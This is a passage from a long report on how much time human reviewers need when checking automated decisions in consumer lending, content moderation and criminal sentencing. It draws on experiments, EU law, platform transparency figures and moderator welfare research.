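Before a lender can set a case weight, it has to decide what its reviewers should do with a file. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend, may accept the score, check the data behind it, or look for facts the software didn't have. These tasks take very different amounts of time.

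### From application to complaint

Software typically approves applicants with high scores, refuses those with low ones and refers the rest to an underwriter. The automatic decisions take seconds, and nobody opens the file. According to the industry newsletter Fintech Takes, lenders have made most consumer credit decisions without meaningful human involvement for decades, including those on $5,000 personal loans and $20,000 credit card limits. Staff time would cost too much for loans of that size.

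Lenders differ in what they show an underwriter after a referral. In a study of more than 30,000 contracts at a large Chinese lender to small businesses, Liu describes loan officers who saw borrowers' personal details and accounting reports, then made phone calls to learn more. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies who all work with automated models. The person who decides may therefore know the applicant only from a colleague's notes.

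A refused applicant may complain or ask for a review. The reviewer then has the original file, the reasons for the refusal and any new evidence the applicant sends. To answer a specific objection, the reviewer may need to phone an employer or ask a credit agency to correct its records.

There is little public evidence on how long these reviews take. Burmeister, Kettemann and Schulz (2025) note a general lack of research on the real conditions in which people review automated credit decisions. A company that sells AI lending software, writing in CUInsight, puts a traditional decision at 5 to 10 minutes, though it has an interest in making human review look slow. At that pace, a reviewer with 420 minutes a day could decide 42 to 84 applications. The bank officers in the fatigue study averaged 46 decisions a day, but these were about changes to existing loans. Neither figure shows how long a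 careful review takes.

### What a reviewer can put right

Suppose the software refers an application because debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income, based on a recorded monthly income of €2,000 and payments of €900. The payslips and bank statements show that the applicant earns €2,500 and paid off a loan in the spring, which cut the payments to €700. The correct share is 28%.

The reviewer first checks that the documents belong to the applicant and that the salary on the payslips matches the deposits in the bank account. They then correct both figures and run the score again. If they leave the wrong data in place and only adjust for it mentally, they may adjust too much or too little, and the error will still be there when the applicant next asks for credit.

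The model may have no input for other facts, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, or two payments missed because an employer paid wages late. A reviewer can take these into account and should note the evidence. The law limits what reviewers may look for. In the EU, a lender assessing a consumer may not use health data or information from social networks.

A reviewer who refuses the loan has to give the real reason. Datta points out in *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?* that the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to an explanation, which can help them repair their credit. An explanation generated from the score may be wrong once a person has reviewed the file. If the reviewer refused because the payslips didn't match the bank deposits, but the letter cites too many recent credit applications, the applicant will try to fix the wrong problem.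 The case weight should therefore include the time it takes to correct the letter.

### Do people improve on the score?

The most detailed experiment on this question involved companies that sell goods to other companies on credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 of these suppliers, which had nearly 500,000 customers between them. The suppliers all used Credit2B, a platform that scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the customer should be allowed to owe. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so spending five minutes on each would take about 580 hours a month.

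At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line. These suppliers could move it up or down if they had information about the customer that the model didn't have. The others still saw only the recommendation, though some could already depart from it within limits set by their employers.

Suppliers' average departure from the recommended credit line grew by 18% more with the slider than in the other group. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and didn't lend more in total. Their late payments, counted from the first day overdue, then fell by 13% more than the other group's.

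The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least data. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. It made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales.

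These suppliers dealt with the same customers month after month, whereas an underwriter at a consumer lender usually assesses an applicant once, on paper. The researchers also followed payments for only two months and did not measure how long decisions took. The experiment suggests that people can improve on a score when they have information the model lacks, but it gives no reason to expect that looking at the same data for longer would help.

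*Rise of the Machines* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment at a large American car lender. Loans decided by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans decided by underwriters, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which lenders usually refer to a person. The gap was widest where underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. If underwriters gain from approving loans, extra review time may only help them find reasons to approve. But the experiment didn't test people who were checking the algorithm's output.

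*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Staff made all the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions with the model's recommendation in front of them. The study found that officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, such as the explanation for a lawsuit or the prospect of help from family.

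Lenders can also encourage reviewers to question the score. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

### What one file cannot show

Even a reviewer who checks every document can't tell from one file whether the score is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match how often people default. Suppose the score gives a group of applicants a 5% chance of default, but the true figure is 10%. A reviewer who approves 20 of them would expect one default and will see two on average, perhaps a year later. That difference could easily be chance. A lender with 2,000 such loans would expect 100 defaults and see about 200, which is very unlikely to be chance.

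Bias is just as hard to see. A model might mark applicants down for a gap in employment, even though people who stopped work to care for children repay as reliably as anyone else. The reviewer checks the file, finds that the gap is real and confirms the refusal. To find the bias, someone has to compare the lender's decisions with repayments across many applicants. In a blog post, Hlophe argues that people should review a system's settings and overall results instead of approving individual outputs they can't make sense of. But overall results won't reveal that one applicant's income is wrong in the file, so a lender needs to check individual files too.

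Wrongful refusals are the hardest errors to find, because someone who never received a loan has no record of repaying it. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive 100 similar applications, and 80 of the applicants in each set would repay.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 100 | 50 |
| Approved applicants who default | 20 | 5 |
| Default rate in the lender's records | 20% | 10% |
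| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0 | 35 |

The lender's records contain everything except the last row, so B looks twice as careful as A. If the lender pays bonuses for low default rates, A will learn to refuse more people. If the lender trains its next model only on loans it has granted, the model won't learn that 35 refused applicants would have repaid.

Costello and colleagues note that most data sets don't show good loans that a lender turned down. Even with access to the platform's records, they couldn't observe refusals directly. In one test, they assumed that the supplier had refused any customer who disappeared from the data, although the customer might have ordered nothing that month.

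A lender could find some wrongful refusals by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. But those who couldn't repay would end up in debt because of the test, and EU law now lets lenders grant consumer credit only if repayment is likely. It is safer to have a second person check the data in a random sample of refused files. If 12 of 200 refusals relied on a wrong income or debt figure, the lender has found a problem in 6% of the sample without waiting for anyone to repay. This check won't catch refusals where the data were right but the prediction was wrong.

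LendingClub, an American lender, selects some borrowers at random for verification. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) use this in *Second Opinions* to study human review, because random selection makes the borrowers who were checked comparable with those who weren't.

The same limit affects seeded errors. A lender has to know the right answer to plant an error, so it can plant a wrong salary but not a wrongful refusal that depends on a judgement about the future.

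### Who answers for the mistake

The reviewer may get the blame even for a pattern that no single file could reveal. Nyilasy and colleagues tested a case like this in the first of their four lending experiments. They asked 302 people to imagine processing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. Participants then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found their team responsible. They weren't told which team member had caused the problem.

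Participants rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Those with a human teammate gave themselves 40.8 on average. Those with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.8, even though the fault could have come entirely from the model.

In the second experiment, 602 people judged an employee as outside observers. They gave the employee about 65 points of blame when the teammate was an AI and between 51 and 54 when it was a person. Participants saw the employee as freer to act when the teammate was an AI, which accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap. They blamed the employee about as much when the team had mixed up file numbers as when it had falsified customers' finances and lent them more than they could afford.

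The third experiment came closest to ordinary file checking. The 296 participants imagined comparing a proposed loan amount with identity documents and payslips, and later learned that the team had approved loans borrowers couldn't repay. Participants gave themselves 58.9 points with an AI teammate and 48.5 with a colleague. Feeling threatened by the AI didn't explain the difference. The fourth experiment, with 601 people, gave similar results.

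The participants were members of an online panel, not loan officers or judges, and the researchers did not vary how much time the employee had. A lender can reduce the risk of misplaced blame by stating in writing what its reviewers answer for. It can reasonably hold a reviewer responsible for missing a wrong salary if the reviewer had time to check the payslip. Somebody with access to all the applications should answer for bias and calibration.

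### The right to a person's review in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. According to the recitals, the review need not lead to a loan.

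The rules have applied since November 20, 2026. They cover credit of up to €100,000, with some exclusions, and no longer exempt loans below €200, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). They also cover many interest-free and "buy now, pay later" arrangements. Mortgages are still excluded, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026).

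This right applies when the assessment involved automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. For example, an applicant can ask for a review if software scored the application and an underwriter then refused it. A lender can't avoid the duty by having someone glance at each file first, as it might under a law that covers only fully automated decisions. The article sets no minimum time for the review and no deadline for finishing it.

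The directive requires lenders to base the assessment on accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify that information appropriately, using independent documents where necessary. They can't rely on credit history alone.

Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) explains that under Germany's new rules, a bank may grant an ordinary instalment loan only if repayment is likely. Previously, it could lend unless it had serious doubts about repayment. A reviewer who ran out of time before resolving a contradiction could therefore approve the loan if the doubt was minor. Refusing is now safer, so a lack of time is more likely to harm applicants who could have repaid.

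Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, can now examine how banks organise this work. Its powers cover staff qualifications and pay systems that create bad incentives, according to APA-OTS's *FMA stärkt den Schutz der Verbraucher:innen bei Konsumkrediten* (2026). A bonus for closing files quickly seems a natural thing for it to examine. The FMA can inspect banks on site but doesn't decide individual disputes.

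### When the lender follows someone else's score

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency made the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a man credit because of his score from the agency SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how the man then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the deletion of data.

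That December, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant credit. EU data protection law restricts such decisions. Without this interpretation, the agency could say that the lender made the decision, while the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

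Because of the ruling, it matters how the lender's reviewers use the score. If they spend a minute on each applicant and refuse almost everyone below a certain score, the lender will struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. A record of the documents reviewers checked, the data they corrected and the facts they weighed against the score would help the lender show otherwise.

### Minutes for referrals and for contested refusals

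A lender can build a case weight from the tasks in the file. As an illustration, it might allow five minutes to read the application, two for each document and six for each contradiction:

minutes = 5 + 2*d* + 6*k*

where *d* is the number of documents and *k* the number of contradictions between them and the data behind the score. A file with three documents that all agree takes 11 minutes. One with six documents and two contradictions takes 29. The lender would need to replace these invented values with times from careful reviews.

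Nobody knows *k* before opening the file, so when a contradiction appears, the software should take other work off the reviewer's list for that day. The minimum review time can depend on the number of documents, which the software can count in advance.

Contested refusals need their own weight. The reviewer has to understand the first decision, study the new evidence, perhaps contact an employer, and write an answer to the applicant's objection. Suppose a first referral takes 15 minutes and a contested refusal 40. Five reviewers with 420 minutes each have 2,100 minutes a day, and they receive 100 referrals and 25 contested refusals. The work takes

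100 × 15 + 25 × 40 = 2,500 minutes

so they are 400 minutes short. A manager who counts every case as 15 minutes will calculate a need for only 1,875 and conclude that the team has time to spare. The contested refusals will probably suffer most, since the quickest way to close one is to confirm the first decision.

Delay also harms applicants. They won't notice whether a file gets 29 minutes of review or 11, but they will notice a queue. If the team in the example keeps its proper review times and hires nobody, after ten working days it will have a backlog of 4,000 minutes, nearly two full days of work for the team. An applicant who needs a car to start a new job may lose more from those two days than from a slightly higher interest rate. The lender can put urgent cases first, but it needs a sixth reviewer to stop the queue from growing.

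Waiting for documents should not count as review time. If an employer takes two days to confirm a salary, a log that doesn't pause would record 48 hours of review for a file the reviewer may have worked on for 12 minutes. Reviewers who often have to wait for replies may also need a limit on open files, because they have to remind themselves of the details each time they return to one.

For very small loans, a full review may cost more than the lender can earn. At an assumed €30 an hour, a forty-minute review costs €20, which is a lot for a €150 purchase. A shopper at a till is also unlikely to wait two days for an answer. The directive's right to a review has no exception for small loans, so lenders have good reason to prevent avoidable disputes. Before refusing anyone, a lender could show the applicant the income and debts its software used and ask whether they are right. Reviewers would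 still have to verify any correction that could change the decision, but they would know which figure to check.

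## Content moderation: fast decisions and harmful material

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, usually much faster than a loan officer decides on a file. A post can keep doing harm while a moderator studies it, and some posts can harm the moderator. Platforms therefore have two reasons to limit the work, accuracy and the moderator's health, and the two can require opposite rules.

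### What software removes and what people see

Meta uses software that recognises copies of posts it has already removed. It also uses classifiers, which estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the software may remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Posts that could lead to serious harm offline, or that are spreading quickly, go to the front of the reviewers' queue.

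Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, not counting adverts and goods for sale. Software made 81% of these removals, but its share varied widely by type of violation.

| Type of violation | Items removed | Share removed by software | Items restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
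| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 46 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16 |

Software recognises spam easily because it is repetitive. Whether a message is bullying or a threat often depends on who sent it to whom, and people still made most of those removals. The last column is approximate because some restorations follow complaints from an earlier period. It also doesn't prove that people decide better than software. Reviewers may be reluctant to overturn a colleague, and a user whose holiday photo was removed has a stronger case than one who did insult somebody.

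Meta has since begun giving language models review work that people used to do. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the models have replaced about half of human review requests and that Meta plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One insider said the models still remove harmless posts and that Meta has too little oversight for such a rapid change.

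Moderators are losing their jobs as a result. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). An earlier decision to end a contract with Telus affected 2,059 workers in Barcelona, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. The number of Meta's moderators in the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today.

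TikTok has cut its moderation staff even more deeply. The company listed 3,738 moderators for the EU, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, Social Media Today reports. In Britain, several hundred jobs were at risk, according to The Express Tribune's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025).

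### Staffing by language

Some teams are very small, which the totals don't show. Kroet (2024) noted in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Meta's 2025 report lists reviewers for each official EU language and gives an overturn rate, the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Overturn rate, Facebook posts |
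|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |

The Spanish team also covers countries outside the EU. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle material that normally contains no language, such as nudity.

Larger teams don't have lower overturn rates. But the low rate for Irish is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since Meta reverses a removal only if somebody notices the mistake, usually because the user complains. A lone moderator also has no colleague to give a second opinion or to cover during illness. A caseload limit for the Maltese reviewer would be easy to set, but the platform would need a plan for posts that arrive after the reviewer reaches it.

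### What the public figures leave out

None of these figures shows how long a moderator spends on a post. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes what large platforms must report under the act, including the error rates of their software and the languages their moderators know, but it doesn't mention time per item. Platforms instead report turnaround time, which includes the time a post waits in a queue.

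Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices of allegedly illegal content, and a person reviewed every notice except duplicates. TikTok's median for reports of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today.

Human moderators made about 6 million of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Their caseload is higher because they also review posts they decide to leave up, but there is no published count of those posts.

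Journalists have found some of the internal targets. The Verge reported in 2019 that an American contractor expected its Facebook moderators to be right 95% of the time. Time magazine reported in 2022 that moderators at a contractor in Nairobi had less than a minute per item on average. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) reported that TikTok's moderators faced impossible performance targets, pay deductions and extensive surveillance. A moderator who can lose pay for being slow has a good reason to skip the earlier messages in a thread.

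Platforms' accuracy figures can also make wrongful removals look like a smaller share of all removals than they are. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. That is a percentage of all content, nearly all of which nobody considered removing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put total removals at under 1% of content. If a platform removes 0.5% of its content, including 0.05% by mistake, one removal in ten is wrong.

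TikTok's figure is more useful because it describes the decisions themselves. According to Social Media Today, the company said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct in the second half of 2025. At that rate, the 98 million automated removals in the first half of 2026 would include about 2.3 million mistakes. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. Neither the accuracy rate nor the reinstatement count measures how many harmful videos stayed up.

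### When seconds are enough

A moderator can responsibly decide in seconds when the rule is clear, the whole item is on the screen and no outside context could change the decision. A photo of a naked adult under a rule against nudity usually meets these conditions, as does the fortieth copy of an advert for a fake investment.

Satire does not meet the last condition. A post may repeat a racist slogan to mock the politician who used it, and the moderator has to know about the politician to recognize the mockery. Reading the account's other posts may settle the question in two minutes. If it doesn't, somebody who follows that country's politics should decide.

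Extra time may not help at all when a post is in an unfamiliar dialect, as with the unfamiliar reporting rules in the emissions experiment. A word that is an insult in one region can be a greeting in another. The responsible decision is to pass the post on, which can take seconds. The employer has to make that possible by counting a referral as finished work.

The time needed to review a long video depends on whether it breaks the rules. If a 40-minute video shows a beheading in the third minute, the moderator can stop there and remove it, although such a quick decision would look careless in a log of review times. Confirming that the video contains nothing forbidden requires watching all of it, which takes 20 minutes at double speed. If software marks suspicious passages and the moderator checks only those, the moderator has not cleared the rest of the video.

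Threats are harder to judge because dismissing a real one or acting on a joke can do serious harm. "I'll kill you" may be a joke between friends about a football match, or a message from a man to a former partner who has moved away to escape him. The moderator needs to see the earlier messages and any sign that the sender knows where the other person lives. A credible threat should go immediately to a specialist who can contact the police. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in reports to law enforcement and in appeals against disabled accounts.

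In coordinated abuse, each message may be harmless on its own. If two hundred accounts each send a journalist the words "we see you", no single message breaks an obvious rule, and a moderator who sees only one will rightly leave it up. Somebody has to look at the accounts together, and software may do this better than a hurried person. Meta gives the example of a hijacked account, where a new location, a changed password and an edited profile each looked innocent to a reviewer but together revealed the theft.

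A daily quota of posts has to allow for this variety. Suppose a clear post takes 20 seconds and a difficult one takes six minutes. In a 420-minute day, a moderator who receives ten difficult posts can also decide 1,080 clear ones. A moderator who receives 30 difficult posts can decide only 720 clear ones. The employer can use case weights to assign work by minutes instead of by number of posts. But many posts look easy until someone reads them, so moderators also need to be able to move a post into the slower category.

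A hurried decision can affect more than the post under review. Meta's matching software removes copies of items already judged to be violations, and its AI systems learn from reviewers' past decisions. If a moderator takes ten seconds to mistake a news photo of a massacre for propaganda, the software may then remove the same photo from thousands of accounts. A platform should therefore require a second review before adding any item to the list its software matches against.

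### The harm of waiting and the harm of haste

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company said the video had about 4,000 views before it was taken down, and that the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them during upload. No rule on review time would have produced an earlier report, but once people were copying the video, any compulsory pause before each removal would have helped it spread.

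A minimum review time causes harm mainly by lengthening the queue. Suppose 1,000 reported posts arrive every hour and ten moderators each need 20 seconds per post. Together they can decide 1,800 posts an hour, which is enough to keep up. With a 60-second minimum they can decide only 600, so the queue grows by at least 400 posts every hour.

| | 20 seconds per post | 60-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
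| Posts decided per hour at full capacity | 1,800 | 600 |
| Posts waiting after one hour | 0 | 400 |
| Wait for a post that arrives then | None | 40 minutes |
| Wait for a post that arrives after eight hours | None | 5 hours 20 minutes |

If a dangerous post gets 100 views a minute, the 40 extra seconds on the moderator's screen add about 67 views, while a 40-minute wait adds 4,000. Putting the most dangerous posts first helps if the software recognises them, but the posts that most need a person are often ones it can't classify.

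Hasty removal does a different kind of harm. A witness to police violence may lose the only public copy of a video, and a small shop that sells through its page may lose its customers. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically, though many were presumably fake. Facebook received 3.8 million complaints and restored about 860,000 accounts. Restoring a post can also come too late to help, for example if it announced a demonstration that has already taken place.

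*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation data from large platforms, found that automated moderation was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, while manual moderation was often slower and more country-specific. This fits the examples above, but platforms send different posts to people than to software, so the study can't show how either would perform on the other's posts.

A platform can sometimes avoid the choice between speed and care by hiding a post while somebody studies it. Let *q* be the chance that the post is dangerous, *h* the harm it does per minute if it is dangerous and visible, and *c* the harm per minute of hiding it if it is harmless. Hiding it during the review does less harm on average if

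*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

or, rearranged, if *q* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*). For a possible threat to somebody's life, *h* might be 50 times *c*, and the platform should hide the post even if the chance of real danger is only about 2%. For a rude joke, where the two harms may be about equal, it should leave the post up unless it probably breaks the rules.

Nobody can measure *h* and *c* precisely, and *c* can be high during an election. Temporary measures also go wrong. When users complained that Facebook was showing their posts to fewer people because of violent or graphic content, it lifted the restriction in about 59% of cases. A hidden post needs a deadline for a person's decision, or it will effectively be removed without review.

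### Limiting exposure to protect the moderator

An exposure limit is the longest time per day that a moderator may spend on distressing material. It is meant to prevent injury, so it makes sense even for moderators whose accuracy never falls. In March 2018 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said the company would limit its moderators to four hours a day of disturbing videos.

A minimum review time can expose moderators to harmful material for longer than necessary. At 20 seconds each, 30 images of child abuse take ten minutes to review. A one-minute minimum would keep them on the moderator's screen for half an hour, even if the moderator recognised each one at once. If a rule requires a minimum, the software should blur the image, turn off the sound and let the moderator decide as soon as the violation is clear.

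The number of cases is also a poor measure of exposure. At 20 seconds each, a moderator can watch 720 clips in four hours, while somebody who reviews long videos might see eight. Hours are a better measure, but the type of material matters too. As an illustration, a platform could allow four hours of distressing material, including no more than one hour of child abuse or torture. Different people find different material hard to bear. The log should record what moderators actually saw, because disturbing scenes also turn up in queues that the software labelled as spam.

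Automation can reduce moderators' exposure to disturbing material or concentrate it. Meta plans to use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should spare people some of the worst work. But suppose a moderator spends 240 minutes a day on disturbing posts and 180 on adverts and spam, and software takes over the adverts and spam. Under a four-hour daily limit on disturbing posts, the platform has to pay for a shorter day of reviewing or give the moderator other work. Without a limit, it can fill all 420 minutes with disturbing posts.

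Fortune (2024) calls the long-term psychological damage to moderators well documented, but the evidence that harm occurs is stronger than the evidence on how many hours are safe. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya gave a Nairobi court medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. A clinical examination is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but everyone examined was suing and there was no comparison group, so the reports can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

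A 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues found more psychological distress among moderators who saw disturbing material more often. This is consistent with exposure causing harm, but participants were surveyed only once, and distressed people may remember more of what they saw. Moderators who had already left because of the work were also harder to reach, which could make the job look safer than it is.

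To find a safe number of hours, a platform would have to follow moderators from their first day, including those who quit, and compare teams with different limits. Since it couldn't ethically give one group more disturbing work for a study, it could reduce exposure for all teams, in a random order over several months, and see whether distress fell first in the teams that changed first. Until somebody does this, a four-hour limit is a precaution that isn't based on a known threshold.

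Moderators' unions want such precautions in writing. In April 2025, unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi with support from the federation UNI Global Union. The alliance's demands include limits on exposure to traumatic content, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health support that continues after people leave the job. Exposure limits and quotas need to change together, because a moderator with a four-hour limit and an unchanged quota would have to watch the same material faster.

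Companies have mostly answered by describing the support they provide. Meta says its contracts require psychological support for reviewers, with individual and group sessions and an independent service available at all hours. TikTok told TBIJ in 2022 that it was expanding its wellness services so that moderators "feel supported mentally and emotionally". Neither statement gives a maximum number of hours. Counselling may help moderators cope with harmful material, but it doesn't reduce their exposure to it.

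### Why an appeal needs more time

The DSA lets a platform remove a post without human involvement. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article sets no minimum review time, so a platform could have someone confirm a language model's answer in three seconds. This raises the same problem as the Cigna doctors' signatures.

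Users' appeals succeed often enough to justify reviewing them carefully. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). As with appeals against insurers' refusals, this percentage isn't the error rate for all decisions.

An appeal deserves more time than a first decision. The user may have explained a joke or named the source of a photo, and the reviewer has to check that. The reviewer also knows the first decision and may accept it as readily as people accept an AI's. Having a different person form a view before seeing the earlier decision helps, although the heart-sound trial suggests that this won't always be enough. When the post is already down, a longer review doesn't expose the public to it, though the user loses something for every hour in the queue.

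Platforms can do this because appeals are much rarer than posts. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the EU in six months. If each reviewer works 125 days of 420 minutes in that time, spending three minutes on each complaint would take about 130 people, and spending ten minutes would take about 430. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts would take about 720 more. Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for EU languages at the time, so ten-minute reviews of both kinds of complaint would have needed about a seventh of them, if the complaints arrived evenly and matched the reviewers' languages.

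Meta's median time from complaint to decision was 0.9 hours for Facebook and Instagram combined. At least half of the complaints therefore got no more than 54 minutes of review, but the figure doesn't show whether the reading took ten minutes or ten seconds. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions falls short of the DSA.

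When people appeal because a post they reported wasn't removed, the post stays up while they wait. Facebook received 1.9 million of these appeals about ordinary posts and removed about 190,000 posts as a result. A platform that puts all appeals in one slow queue will leave some threats visible for longer. It should check these appeals quickly for signs of danger, hide the post if necessary, and then take the time for a full review.

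Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including those about harmful posts left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. In the first half of 2025, they issued 491 decisions about Facebook and reversed the platform in 295 of them. Their decisions don't bind the platform, and Meta reports implementing 32%.

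## Sentencing: a judge who must give reasons

A judge hears from the prosecution and the defence before sentencing someone, whereas a moderator usually decides on a post before its author has had a say. The judge also gives reasons that a higher court can review. A machine's score is one item in the sentencing process, so a review-time rule for the score alone would cover only a small part of the judge's work.

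### Scores, search tools and drafts

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend again, using records of people with similar histories. Most of these tools are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes almost all of them as weighted checklists that add up points for each answer. Its *Online Appendix* (2023) lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, identified only one working tool built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

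The output of newer AI tools tends to reach the judge through other people's work. In Australia, BarristerAI now helps lawyers find comparable cases, assess sentencing ranges and draft submissions on sentence, according to *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers* (Lagonsin, 2026). The judge sees only the lawyer's argument, so if the software has overlooked a more lenient case, the other side or the judge has to find it.

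Every probation officer in England and Wales has a tool that records and transcribes conversations with offenders, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. Probation officers also write reports for sentencing judges, so a transcription mistake could end up in a report. The ministry plans to develop AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, and to test them in controlled settings first.

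In February 2026, about six civil judges in Los Angeles began testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarises legal papers and drafts rulings. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the court's contract includes a plan to test it in criminal cases too. The Michigan Supreme Court already uses the tool to review requests for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026).

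The Los Angeles judges must review and edit each draft before they adopt it, but a judge could meet that rule by changing only a comma. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told the Los Angeles Times that a draft greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it. Some judges have evidently checked too little. CalMatters reports that the US Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions that contained serious factual errors.

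### How sentencing differs from bail and parole

Researchers have gathered much of their evidence on risk scores from bail and parole decisions, which ask different questions.

| Decision | When it comes | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Before trial | Will this person return to court and stay out of trouble? |
| Sentencing | After conviction | What punishment is right, and what should it achieve? |
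| Parole | During a prison sentence | Is it safe to release this person early? |

Bail decisions suit researchers because they are mostly about prediction. If a judge releases someone, court records later show whether that person returned to court. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done, but researchers can estimate it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists four purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping the offender away from the public. Retribution depends on what the offender did and how much they are to blame, and a prediction of future crime can't measure either.

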